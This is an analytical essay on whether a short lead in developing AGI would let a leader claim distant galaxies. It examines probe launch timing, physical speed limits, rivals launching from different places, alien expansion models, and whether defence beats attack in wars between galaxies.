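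Because galaxies are so far away, the same rule favors waiting much longer before launching toward them. If a party's launch energy doubles every year and it always sends the same mass of probes, waiting another year makes the probes arrive sooner until γ reaches about 1,300 for Andromeda and about 26,000 for a galaxy a billion light years away. If engineering limits keep probes well below those values, a party should launch for the distant galaxies as soon as it reaches the practical maximum speed, and no earlier. The leader's head start is then the gap between the dates on which the two sides reach that maximum. Launching its first working probe two years sooner gains the leader only some nearby stars.

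Sandberg draws a similar conclusion. A competitor with more resources would be irrational to launch early unless it expected the remaining speed gains from research to be smaller than its resource advantage. Rational groups might therefore all wait until their technology was mature. But several readers of Armstrong's *To reduce astronomical waste* pointed out that launching early does not rule out launching again later.

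### More energy, or fewer probes

When both sides have mature technology, speed depends on resources. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and can convert matter into energy perfectly. A group with resource mass R that launches N probes of mass m gets a gamma factor of R/(Nm). The richer group copies the poorer one's list of targets, sends probes of the same mass at slightly higher speed, and reaches every target first. In this model, a follower 1% richer than the leader has a gamma factor 1% higher. If the leader flies at γ = 100 or less, the table above shows that this is enough to cancel a one-year head start at Andromeda and any galaxy farther away.

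The poorer group can give up most of its targets to win a few. A group with a quarter of its rival's resources can send faster probes if it sends fewer than a quarter as many. If the richer group knows which targets the other has picked, it can concentrate its own resources on them, but it then fails to get everything it wanted, at least at first. This is a Colonel Blotto game, in which each side spreads a fixed budget over many battlefields without knowing where the other will concentrate, so both do best to randomise. Sandberg's finding that the richer group takes everything therefore holds only if that group can see what the other is doing.

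Transparency favours the rich, so Sandberg suggests that the weaker group may want to launch early and in secret. A footnote in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog essay on the engineering, gives reason to doubt that a launch could be hidden. A full campaign would need a few thousandths of the Sun's output and thousands of launchers, each hundreds of times longer than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Nobody could hide that inside the solar system. A few probes would take far less energy, since accelerating one kilogram to 90% of light speed takes about a thousandth of the electricity the world generates in a year. But the launcher would still be hard to hide, because a delicate payload must accelerate over a long distance.

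A few early probes could matter because of another of Sandberg's results, which he calls the near-far strategy. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and group 2 has the other 20%. Both want a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 goes straight there at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can manage only 55% and would take 361 years. It spreads to nearby stars first, converts what it finds there into energy, and only then launches for the real target. The mass it has gathered after t years is

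R₂(t) = (4π/3) × ρ × v₂³ × t³

where ρ is the density of matter, 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, and v₂ is its speed of 55%. Because the total grows with the cube of the time, a short delay buys a lot of speed. Group 2 arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of its richer rival. Gathering for less than seven years yields too little energy, and gathering for more than 40 uses up the time that the speed would save.

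With Sandberg's numbers, the formula gives a best gathering time of twelve or thirteen years, long enough to spread about seven light years and use up five or six solar systems. The model assumes that group 2 can burn a star's worth of matter as soon as it arrives, and Sandberg warns that a long setup time could defeat the strategy. He and Armstrong had earlier estimated that time at about 40 years. With 40 years added, group 2 reaches the 200-light-year target about fifteen years after group 1. It still wins at targets more than about 275 light years away, because the benefit of speed grows with distance while the delay stays the same.

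Group 1 also has to ignore the nearby stars, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It could instead send faster probes to those stars, take them first, and then launch for the far target. If group 1 is watching, group 2 can keep its seven-light-year neighbourhood only by leaving about four years before group 1 responds. A secret launch could give group 2 that head start.

After AGI, the near-far strategy therefore probably favours the leader. A head start of a year or two outweighs a modest difference in speed only at the nearest stars, and a leader that takes them denies them to everyone else. But the leader gains less from them than the example suggests. The radius that a party must harvest grows only with the cube root of the gamma factor it wants, so reaching γ = 100 million takes a region just 464 times wider than reaching γ = 2. Once both sides have enough energy to fly as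 fast as their probes can survive, more stars would add little speed.

### What limits the speed

Sunlight could supply more energy than probes can use. With the Dyson swarm and launcher efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, 27 days of the Sun's output would launch 165 billion one-kilogram probes, or 40 per galaxy, at γ = 10,000. A follower with 1% of the Sun's output could launch as many in about seven years. The launcher would be the bigger problem. At an acceleration of a hundred times Earth's gravity, it would have to be 95 light years long. If the payload could survive a million times Earth's gravity, the launcher would still have to be 600 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

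Probes also have to stop. Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect engine, which turns all its fuel into light, a probe must weigh 3.7 times its payload at launch if it flies at γ = 2, and 20 times at γ = 10. With his figure for fusion exhaust, a probe at γ = 3.7 would weigh 17 million times its payload, or 500 tons for Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes braking with a magnetic sail instead, a field kilometres across that drags against the thin gas outside the target galaxy for hundreds or thousands of light years, and if that works, braking fuel no longer sets the limit.

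Heavier probes can travel faster through dust. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives a collision if the grain's kinetic energy is less than the energy that holds the probe's atoms together, which for diamond is 66 megajoules per kilogram. To survive a 2.5-microgram grain, a 30-gram probe has to stay below 13% of light speed. A ten-kilogram probe could survive the same grain at a Lorentz factor of 3.9, and a one-ton probe at nearly 300. He notes that this is pessimistic, since a real impact blows a narrow cone through the probe and may leave the rest intact.

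Gas acts on a fast probe like a particle beam. In the Milky Way it delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 2 and 150 at γ = 3. A one-metre iron cube would reach its melting point at γ = 12, and a metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre at γ = 96. The space between galaxies has perhaps a hundred thousand times fewer atoms, so heating is worst when the probe leaves the Milky Way and when it arrives. At γ of about 100 million, the leftover radiation from the Big Bang becomes dangerous in itself. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, add that a craft moving that fast may scatter the radiation in a pattern visible from far away, so the fastest fleets might not be able to travel in secret.

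A thicker shield, a thinner rod or a stronger magnet raises these speed limits slightly. In the dust model, the gap between the probe's speed and the speed of light is inversely proportional to the square of the probe's mass. Sandberg writes that neither side has an advantage once both groups' probes are at the limit, but this is true only if the limit is exactly the same for both. If the follower has 1% more shielding, its limit is higher, and the earlier table shows how small a difference it needs to catch up.

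A probe's speed also affects how many galaxies it can ever reach. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that probes can reach 72% of the maximum volume at 90% of light speed and 97% at 99%, and finds little reason to go faster. Those percentages are the cubes of the speeds, and they assume that the probe never slows down. Armstrong and Sandberg account for the slowing that comes with cosmic expansion and calculate a reach of 4.09 billion parsecs at 99%, against 4.71 billion for light, which gives 65% of the volume. Going faster than 99% would therefore add a good deal of volume, and a faster follower would reach billions of galaxies that the leader's probes never could.

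A party with slower probes can recover part of this by stopping to refuel. A probe launched once at half the speed of light reaches 1.24 billion parsecs. If it stops every billion years and a fresh probe sets off at half the speed of light, the chain reaches 2.31 billion parsecs, giving it more than six times the volume. Each stop takes decades, which a billion-year leg easily makes up for, so a leader that coasts would lose to an equally fast follower that refuels. Sandberg finds that the gain in reachable volume is greatest at about 80% of light speed and shrinks as probes approach light speed.

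### Can the leader upgrade after launch?

A leader whose first probes were too slow could radio improved designs to the bases those probes had already founded. Radio travels faster than any probe, and the bases are farther out than home, so they could launch faster probes before the follower's went past. Commenters on *To reduce astronomical waste* made a similar suggestion, arguing that settled worlds would do much of the research because there would be many more of them. *Relativistic Colonization* puts the researchers on the probe. If they found a way to speed up from 99% to 99.9% of light speed in flight, their probe would stay ahead of anything launched later at 99.9%.

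Getting the design to the front is easy. A message sent a year after launch catches a probe at γ = 3.7 when it is 26 light years out, and a base gets its instructions at light speed. The difficulty is building the launcher in time. The leader's probe reaches a site at distance r before the follower's does by

T − r × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

and this is always less than T. Within that period the leader's base has to start mining, build a power supply and a launcher, and fire. With a one-year head start and gamma factors of 3.7 and 3.8, it has nine and a half months at a site 100 light years away, and no time at all at 470. To grow from a 30-gram replicator to a million tons of equipment takes 35 doublings, which is three years if industry doubles every month and eight months if it doubles every week. At the 40 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed, the follower's probe would be long gone.

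So the reply works if the head start is longer than it takes to build a launcher from scratch at a new star. A lead of a century could be enough, but a lead of months would be enough only if the leader's machines doubled about once a week in an unfamiliar system. A leader with machines like that might not face a serious rival at home.

Upgrading in flight avoids the construction delay but needs fuel. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed roughly triples a probe's energy. A perfect engine would burn two-thirds of the probe's mass, and a fusion rocket would have to start 16,000 times heavier than it finished. Collecting fuel along the way doesn't help much because, as a commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* objected, the probe must either bring that matter up to its own speed or stop for it. The post's author replied that stops could be rare enough to keep the average above 90% of light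 speed, but a probe that averages 90% falls far behind one that holds 99%. Booster stations in the Milky Way's halo, which *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* mentions, could speed up the leader's early probes to preserve their lead. But the stations would have to be thousands of light years out, and the leader's slower probes arrive first only within a few hundred.

### When a short head start decides

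The leader's best case is that both sides have copied the same design and fly at the practical maximum speed, but the leader reached that maximum a year sooner. Even then, small differences in speed can erase the lead over a flight of a billion years or more. If identical launchers fire identical probes at speeds that vary by one part in a hundred million, arrivals a billion light years away will be spread over about ten years. A year's head start therefore only slightly improves the leader's odds in each galaxy. Sandberg expects launching at the speed limit to become a gamble that one's own probe gets through and the rival's doesn't. Each side might then send large numbers of unreliable probes as "lottery tickets", with its odds depending on how many it has the resources to launch.

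Steering well matters more than launching early. A galaxy ten billion light years away appears to us as it was ten billion years ago, so whoever aims at it has to predict where its matter will be more than twenty billion years after that light left. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* predicts that probes will correct their course in flight, with sideways changes of ten thousand kilometres per second or more. At 90% of light speed, that turns the probe by about one degree. One such turn halfway through a billion-light-year flight adds 38,000 light years to the route. A follower who avoided it with a slightly better forecast of where galaxies drift would save tens of thousands of years, far more than a one-year head start. Shorter braking also saves time, but less. A probe that brakes steadily to a stop from 90% of light speed arrives a year earlier for every two light years it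 cuts from its braking distance.

None of this matters much for nearby stars, because a probe crossing fifty light years has little room for errors to build up. A leader one year ahead gets there first unless the follower's probes are markedly faster. To take distant galaxies with a head start of months, the leader would need the two sides' probes to match to within about a part in a billion in speed, aim and braking. Otherwise, the leader's probes would need gamma factors in the tens of thousands, at which no improvement by the follower could make up the time. The leader would also need a probe for every star, or a rule that gives a whole galaxy to the first arrival. Without those conditions, the leader would need a head start of tens of thousands of years to reliably win galaxies a billion light years away.

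## Who gets what when rivals launch from different places?

Rivals launching from Earth have the same distance to cover, so a small head start can be enough to reach every galaxy first. If they launch from places light years apart, each side is nearer to some galaxies. To reach the galaxies nearer its rival first, the leader needs a head start long enough to make up for the extra distance.

### Two launchers, equal speeds

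Suppose the launchers are a distance D apart, both sides' probes fly at speed v, and the leader launches T years before the follower. If a target is r₁ from the leader and r₂ from the follower, the leader's probe arrives at time r₁/v and the follower's at T + r₂/v. The follower gets there first if

r₁ − r₂ > vT

The right-hand side is how far the leader's probes have flown by the time the follower launches. With no head start, this distance is zero, so the boundary is the plane midway between the launchers and each side gets half. With a head start, the boundary is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the follower and opens away from the leader. On the line between the launchers, it passes (D − vT)/2 from the follower.

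At distances much larger than D the bowl becomes a cone. If θ is the angle between a target and the line running from leader to follower, the target is D cos θ nearer to the follower, which therefore wins wherever cos θ is greater than vT/D. The cone covers a fixed fraction of the sky:

follower's share = (1 − vT/D) / 2

The follower's share reaches zero when vT equals D, because the leader's first probes arrive at the follower's base just as the follower launches. This new calculation assumes flat, non-expanding space and the first-arrival rule. The table shows results for probes flying close to light speed.

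| Follower's base | Distance from leader on Earth | Follower's share after a one-year head start | Head start that leaves it nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 light minutes | 0 | 22 minutes or less |
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 light years | 39% | 4.4 years |
| A star 100 light years away | 100 light years | 49.5% | 100 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 49.99998% | 2.5 million years |

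A Martian colony with its own launchers is no better off than a second country on Earth. A rival at Alpha Centauri that launches a year after the leader gets about 39%, and the leader gets 61%. If both sides' probes travelled at half the speed of light, the leader's would cover only half a light year in that year, and the follower's share would rise to 44%. A rival in Andromeda gets almost exactly half, but with 20 billion galaxies at stake it still loses about 4,000 by launching a year late.

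Each side can also reach some galaxies that the other never can, because their reachable universes have different centres. If both launched today at nearly the speed of light, a party in Andromeda could reach about two million galaxies that are out of reach from Earth, and a party at Alpha Centauri could reach about four such galaxies. Sandberg notes that a group can permanently outrun its rivals by settling beyond their horizon.

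### The same geometry in an expanding universe

The flat-space result still holds if we measure distances on a map that expands with the universe. Galaxies stay nearly fixed on this map, whose positions are called comoving coordinates. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) also rescales time, dividing each short interval by the size of the universe at that moment. This leaves local speeds unchanged, so a probe that holds its speed relative to nearby galaxies crosses the map at a constant rate.

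Coasting probes slow down, but settlers who stop to refuel can launch again at full speed. Hanson and colleagues therefore compare a civilisation's frontier to an aeroplane, whose engines keep it at a steady speed relative to the air.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, derived the hyperboloid this way and calculated the volume on each side. He replaced vT with the map distance the leader covers before the follower starts. For a one-year head start beginning today, that distance is still v times one year, since the universe hardly grows in a year. When the distance between the launchers is small compared with how far their probes can eventually go, his formula for the follower's volume reduces to the share given above.

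Real galaxies are clumped, so probes that hop from one to the next cannot travel in straight lines. Olson tested how much this matters on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies within half a billion light years, allowing no jump longer than 60 million light years. The shortest route was on average 1.1% longer than the straight line, with a standard deviation of 0.85%. A smooth frontier is therefore a good approximation, but 1.1% of half a billion light years is 5.5 million light years. Two parties starting in different galaxies would take different routes, and the chance placement of galaxies along them would affect who reaches a given border galaxy first far more than a year's head start would.

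### Several launchers, or unequal speeds

If many parties launch equally fast probes at once, each gets the region nearer to it than to any other party, called its Voronoi cell. Parties on the outside of the group get cells that widen without limit, while a party surrounded by others gets a cell closed on all sides.

For example, suppose a party at the Sun has four rivals spread evenly around it, each 10 light years away. Its cell is a tetrahedron whose faces are five light years from the Sun, with a volume of about 1,700 cubic light years. At the local density of stars, the cell contains about seven systems. The four rivals each get a quarter of the galaxies. The party at the Sun would need a head start of more than 3.3 years to win any galaxies and 10 years to win them all.

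It takes fewer rivals to enclose a civilisation in a universe with a horizon than in one without. Olson calls a civilisation "trapped" if it meets a neighbour's border in every direction before it reaches its own maximum range. In one of his examples, a young civilisation has two older neighbours, each 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, which are just becoming visible as it sets out. They trap it if all three expand faster than 76% of light speed. His formula gives a threshold of 29% if the neighbours are on opposite sides of the sky.

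Unequal speeds have a similar effect. If both parties launch together and the slower one's probes fly at a fraction k of the faster one's speed, the slower party gets there first only where its distance is less than k times its rival's distance. These points fill a ball of radius

kD / (1 − k²)

The ball contains the slower party, but its centre is a little farther from the rival. If the Sun's probes fly at 90% of light speed and Alpha Centauri's at 99%, the Sun's ball has a radius of 23 light years and contains about 200 star systems, and Alpha Centauri gets everything else. If the speeds are the same but the faster party starts in Andromeda, the Milky Way's ball has a radius of 13 million light years and would contain eight or nine galaxies at average density.

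Distance protects the slower party against small differences in speed. If the Milky Way's probes were slower than Andromeda's by less than about one part in 7,000, the Milky Way would still hold galaxies all the way to the horizon on the side facing away from Andromeda. For the Sun to do the same against the much closer Alpha Centauri, its probes could be slower by only about one part in four billion. A head start makes the slower party's region larger, but the region is still finite.

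### Could the follower make itself a separate origin?

If a leader and a follower both start from Earth and their probes are equally fast, the follower cannot catch up by settling a nearby star and launching for other galaxies from there. The follower's route through the star is at least as long as the leader's direct route from Earth. Because the leader also starts earlier, it arrives first at every galaxy. The time the follower spends building a launcher at the star delays it further.

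The follower would need to have settlers on the way before the leader launched. Suppose it sent a ship to Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed, 20 years before the leader's first fast probes. The trip takes 22 years, so the ship would arrive two years after the leader's launch. If it could then launch equally fast probes immediately, the follower would get 27% of the distant galaxies. Each year of building would reduce that share by 11 percentage points, and after about two years and four months the share would reach zero. With the 40 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for setting up, the ship would have to leave about 58 years before the leader launched for the follower to get any share. A country that started only once it was worried about losing an AGI race could hardly finish in time.

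Sandberg's near-far strategy is no exception, since the leader can take the nearby stars first. So countries on Earth with similar technology can't launch from separate origins unless someone has already settled another star.

### Racing aliens

Alien civilisations, if there are any, would start out in different places from us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes from millions of galaxies could already have reached us. None seem to have arrived, which could mean that expanding civilisations are rare, or that they began too recently or too far away to have reached us. How much an Earth-based leader could take depends on which explanation is right.

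Sandberg estimates that if there are λ civilisations per unit of volume, neighbours are typically about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3) apart. If they expand at nearly light speed, their territories start to overlap after about 0.5 × λ^(−1/3) divided by the speed of light. He calls λ a rate per unit of space and time, but the formula only gives a distance if λ is a density in space.

He concludes that a civilisation that knows λ should concentrate on targets around λ^(−1/3) away. There is little matter much closer than that, and somebody else will probably have claimed anything much farther out. With one civilisation in every cube a billion light years on a side, for example, the main targets would be about a billion light years away. Using Ord's galaxy density, each civilisation would get an average of roughly 900,000 of the 20 billion galaxies in reach.

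Nobody knows λ, so Sandberg also considers a civilisation that thinks every order of magnitude of λ is equally likely. Such a civilisation should give equal priority to each doubling of distance, out to the horizon. There is no competition if civilisations are so rare that the nearest is out of reach. Sandberg's formula for this threshold gives about 18 civilisations per reachable universe, apparently because he inverted the fraction. The corrected formula gives one, as the argument requires.

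### A rival we can see

Olson (2016) considers what it would mean to see another civilisation just beginning to expand. By the time the light reaches us, the other civilisation's frontier, moving at speed v, has covered a fraction v/c of the distance to us. If we launch at that moment at the same speed, we get (1 − v/c)/2 of the far galaxies, or 0.5% at 99% of light speed.

Because of the horizon, a neighbour can't reach everything that we can, so we lose slightly less to it. The table shows the results of Olson's formulas for a rival 3 billion light years away, with volumes converted to galaxies using Ord's density.

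| Both sides' speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies we could take alone | Galaxies we could take with the rival | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 35% |
| 75% | 7.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 16% |
| 90% | 12.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 6% |
| 99% | 17 billion | 0.1 billion | 0.6% |

If both sides can travel faster, the latecomer ends up with more, up to about 75% of light speed. Above that, extra speed helps the first mover so much that the latecomer ends up with less. The distance to the rival matters surprisingly little. Olson found that moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light years away, the farthest he considers plausible, changes our final volume by only about a factor of two.

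Olson points out that these are best cases, because he assumes that we see the rival at the very start of its expansion and that no others are still hidden from us.

### A universe filling up

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled a universe with many expanding civilisations. He borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for bubbles of a new phase forming in the early universe. Civilisations appear at random places and times, at a rate f per unit of volume, and each spreads as a sphere until it meets others. If V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation born at time t′ would fill by time t, the fraction of space still unclaimed is

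g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

The integral is the expected number of civilisations that could have reached a given point by now. The chance that none has reached it falls exponentially as that number grows. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) adapts the model to separate galaxies instead of continuous space.

In Olson's default scenario, frontiers move at half the speed of light and a civilisation needs 100 million years to make full use of the matter it reaches. One new expanding civilisation appears per billion years in a volume of 100 cubes, each a billion light years on a side. Today 88% of the universe would already be taken. A civilisation that started expanding now would end up with an average of 0.31 of one such cube, or about 280,000 galaxies. Light sent today will eventually cross 20,000 cubes, so that civilisation's share would be less than 0.002% of the reachable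 universe. Very early civilisations would get hundreds of times more than one starting now.

Olson picked these numbers for convenience and doesn't claim they are likely. They also conflict with what we see. In this scenario, engineered galaxies would be visible from more than 99% of the places still unclaimed today, and astronomers have found none.

But an empty sky is weak evidence against rivals if expansion is fast. In another of Olson's scenarios, frontiers move at 94% of light speed and do not visibly alter a region for 800 million years after reaching it. Expanders have claimed 98.8% of the universe by now, yet they are visible from only 2.5% of the unclaimed remainder. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), Olson again found that we might see nobody beyond the Milky Way even though others have filled a substantial fraction of the universe.

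News of a fast expansion travels only slightly faster than the expansion itself. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) multiplies the expected number of visible civilisations by 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, to exclude those that would already have reached us. The factor is 88% at half the speed of light but only 3% at 99%.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machine expansion at any speed might be hard to see if it does not harvest the energy of whole galaxies. Failing to see a frontier would then be even weaker evidence that none exists.

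Speed matters much more than numbers in Olson's model. The volume a type of civilisation claims depends on how often it appears times the cube of its speed, so expanders at 1% of light speed would have to be 125,000 times as common as those at 50% to claim as much. Quick settlement matters more as space gets crowded. Olson compared frontiers that moved at 52% of light speed and took 100 million years to settle with frontiers that moved at 50% and took 10 million. The faster-moving frontiers did better if they started early, and the slower ones did better if they started late.

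### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues tried to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. Their model has three parameters, which they estimate as follows.

- **How sharply the chance of advanced life rises with time.** If evolution must pass through n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. From the timing of events in Earth's history, and some corrections for cosmic expansion and for whole galaxies, they take n = 6 as a middle value, with 3 to 12 plausible.
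- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They treat today's date as a typical time for one to be born, which fixes the overall rate to within about a factor of two.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would look enormous in our sky, larger than the full Moon. As we see none, they conclude that grabby civilisations probably spread at more than half the speed of light.

The argument for believing in grabby aliens is that humans seem to have appeared early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and if the chance of a civilisation appearing grows as t⁶, late arrivals are much more likely. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, nobody like us can appear later, so our early appearance is not surprising.

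On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues include small galaxies that Ord's figure leaves out, so by their count the reachable universe would hold nearly 40 billion. An Earth-based leader would get between 0.0003% and 0.08% of them.

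Much of this depends on a single observation, the date at which humans appeared. That date is also much less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot produce advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require a harsh limit on habitability, and that a model with a few simple parameters should not depend on life following Earth's path. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but humanity's date is still only one data point. If advanced life is very rare, there may be no rival within reach, and an Earth-based leader could still have all 20 billion reachable galaxies.

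Alien civilisations would reduce the number of galaxies available to Earth without helping the follower on Earth. If they left Earth a region of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, with a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years, the first probes launched from Earth would still take all of it under the first-arrival rule, provided rival probes were equally fast. An AGI lead of months would also matter little at the border with the aliens. Launching ten months earlier pushes the boundary outwards by five light months along the line between two equally fast civilisations.

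A civilisation loses more by waiting when it has neighbours. In a region of the size that Hanson and colleagues predict, with neighbours expanding at nearly light speed on all sides, a year's wait would lose between one part in a billion and one part in a hundred million of the galaxies it could have had, compared with one part in 5.5 billion for a lone civilisation. Even with neighbours, Earth would lose at most about 0.001% of those galaxies by waiting a thousand years.

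## Does arriving first mean keeping what you reach?

The first-arrival rule is a prediction about who would win a fight, because no court enforces it between the stars. It is accurate if a holder can nearly always beat a stronger newcomer, which requires defence to take far fewer resources than attack.

Military scholars compare the costs of attack and defence as a ratio. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (Goodman, 2024) gives the example of a state that has to spend three million dollars on weapons to overcome a million dollars of defences, a balance of 3:1. A ratio a little above 1:1 would not be enough to ensure that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because the attacker chooses where to strike. A follower that held ten stars could send the output of all ten against one of the leader's, which would have to stop ten times what it could produce itself. The leader's other stars might be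 too far away to help, since a call for help travels no faster than light. To be safe from that follower without help, the star would need a ratio of more than 10:1.

The holder also needs time to build its defences, and a leader that lands one year before the follower may have built almost nothing.

### Burning the prize

Sandberg treats claimed resources as inviolable because an occupant could burn them before an invader took them. If both sides want only resources and both understand the threat, nobody invades, even when the occupant is much weaker than the invader.

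The threat does not deter an invader with other goals. If the follower finds the leader's plans for a galaxy horrifying and mainly wants to prevent them, burning the galaxy achieves the follower's main goal.

The argument is also weak because invading can take so little energy that the risk of getting nothing hardly matters. A one-kilogram probe at a gamma factor of 3.7 carries 2.4 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, and the Sun emits 1.6 billion times as much every second. A one-in-a-billion chance of capturing one second of a Sun-like star's output would, on average, return the energy spent on the launch. By the time a follower's probe discovers that the leader arrived first, the follower has already spent that energy, so going ahead takes almost no more.

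Carrying out the threat to burn the galaxy would also ruin the occupant. If an invader demands a tenth of the galaxy, the occupant loses less by handing it over than by burning everything, unless it has already built machines that will carry out the threat automatically. Sandberg calls the threat credible but doesn't explain how the occupant would commit itself to carrying it out.

The most important point for a short lead is that only a mature civilisation can make the threat. The Sun will take about five billion years to use up its remaining fuel at its present rate, so wasting that fuel within a century would mean burning it 50 million times faster. A 30-gram replicator that landed last year could not ruin a star, or even a large asteroid. Latecomers can also use the deterrent, because once a follower has enough industry at a star to ruin it, the leader has the same reason to leave it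 alone.

### War between two mature galaxies

In his November 2025 essay, Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. He warned that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. In his scenario, each galaxy has a single civilisation that fills it and uses all of its energy. The two civilisations are about equally strong, and both have built everything that known physics allows. He thought this was close to the best case for an attacker, because most galaxies are much farther apart.

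The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. Collectors around billions of stars would power the beams, and the space between galaxies is so empty that almost none of the light would be lost. Millidge estimates that a galaxy could put 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across, enough to tear the Earth apart in about a millisecond. (He and Wiblin both say microseconds, but their figures work out to a millisecond.) The target would get no warning, because no light from the attack could arrive before the beam.

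The beam is hard to aim. The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict five million years of movement. Stars, planets and the black hole at a galaxy's centre move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat with an engine does not. The next table gives a new calculation, ignoring gravity, of how far a target can stray during the delay if it changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace.

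| Distance from attacker to target | Movement the attacker must predict | How far the target can stray |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 17 minutes | 1 km |
| 4.4 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 8.8 years | 280,000 km |
| 50,000 light years (across much of the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | 3.2 billion km |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

A beam with a radius of 250 kilometres would have to sweep an area about 400 quadrillion times its own size to be sure of hitting that one habitat from Andromeda. Millidge's ideal defender therefore strips the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which each carry fuel for billions of years and change course at random. It treats anything that has to stay put as expendable. This defence wastes some energy, and it slows the civilisation's thinking because large minds work fastest when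 their parts are close together.

Millidge's attacker would fire self-guided slugs at 90% to 99% of light speed, some as small as golf balls and some as large as moons. During the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight, they would map the target galaxy, pick out individual habitats and steer into them. But the flash of the launch would arrive first. At 90% of light speed, a slug from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the flash (Millidge rounds this to 250,000). A defender that missed the launch might still notice the slug running into thin gas at the edge of the galaxy, decades or centuries before impact.

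The defender can then use a laser to blind the slug's sensors and boil off a little of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Since nearly all of space is empty, a slug that misses its target will probably never hit anything. Shining a laser at the slug from close by is easier than accelerating a heavy object to nearly the speed of light, as the attacker has to do.

Millidge doesn't consider much faster slugs, which would give less warning. The delay between flash and slug shrinks with the square of the gamma factor, so at γ = 10,000 a slug from Andromeda would arrive less than five days after the flash. The gas inside a galaxy makes such speeds impractical for anything that has to steer. Sandberg's iron cube melts at γ = 12, which still leaves the defender 8,700 years of warning, and his thin rod reaches its limit at γ = 96, which leaves about 140 years.

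Invasion ships have to brake as they arrive, which reveals them to the defenders. A braking rocket points its exhaust at its destination, and Millidge expects a large fleet to do this for thousands of years. A magnetic sail needs no fuel, but its drag against the surrounding gas also gives off radiation. The ships that survive then face an established industry with almost none of their own, and any reinforcements are millions of years away. Millidge thinks invasion could work only at the end of a long bombardment, when small replicators might slip through damaged defences, multiply in hiding and attack from inside.

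He concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, so wars between mature galaxies should be rare. One exception is an attacker that hates the defender for ideological reasons and is willing to sustain a siege for millions of years. Another is a young civilisation that still clusters around its stars, which an attacker could wipe out with few resources in a surprise first strike. He also expects defenders to have a much smaller advantage when the two sides are neighbouring stars or rival factions in one galaxy.

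This is why Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it. He argues that even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would end up with more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. What people on Earth do in the next few centuries could therefore have permanent effects.

### Objections to defence-dominance

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned online critique, makes nine objections to Millidge's reasoning but still agrees that defence probably wins. It is not a careful piece of work, because it has projectiles arriving years before their own light, which is impossible, but several of its points are good.

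The one it presses hardest is that laser beams spread. Millidge thinks mirrors thousands of kilometres across would be wide enough to hit Andromeda, and the critique puts the necessary width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. Both are wrong. The critique's own formula is

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror

For a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and a spot 100 kilometres in radius, this gives a width of 3 × 10¹¹ metres, or twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's mirrors are about a hundred thousand times too small, and the critique's are hundreds or thousands of times too large. A Dyson swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit could produce a spot 250 kilometres in radius if its parts stayed aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength. That is far harder than Millidge supposed, but a civilisation that runs a galaxy might manage it, so the correction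 helps the defender.

The critique also argues that deflecting a slug takes much more than a nudge. In its example, a billion-kilogram slug travelling at 90% of light speed is one light hour from its target. Pushing it 100 kilometres off course in the remaining 4,000 seconds takes a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would require 10²⁰ joules. If the defender first sees the slug at that distance, only 400 seconds remain when the light arrives, so the push has to be ten times harder. But the slug carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still uses a hundred thousand times less energy than the attacker did.

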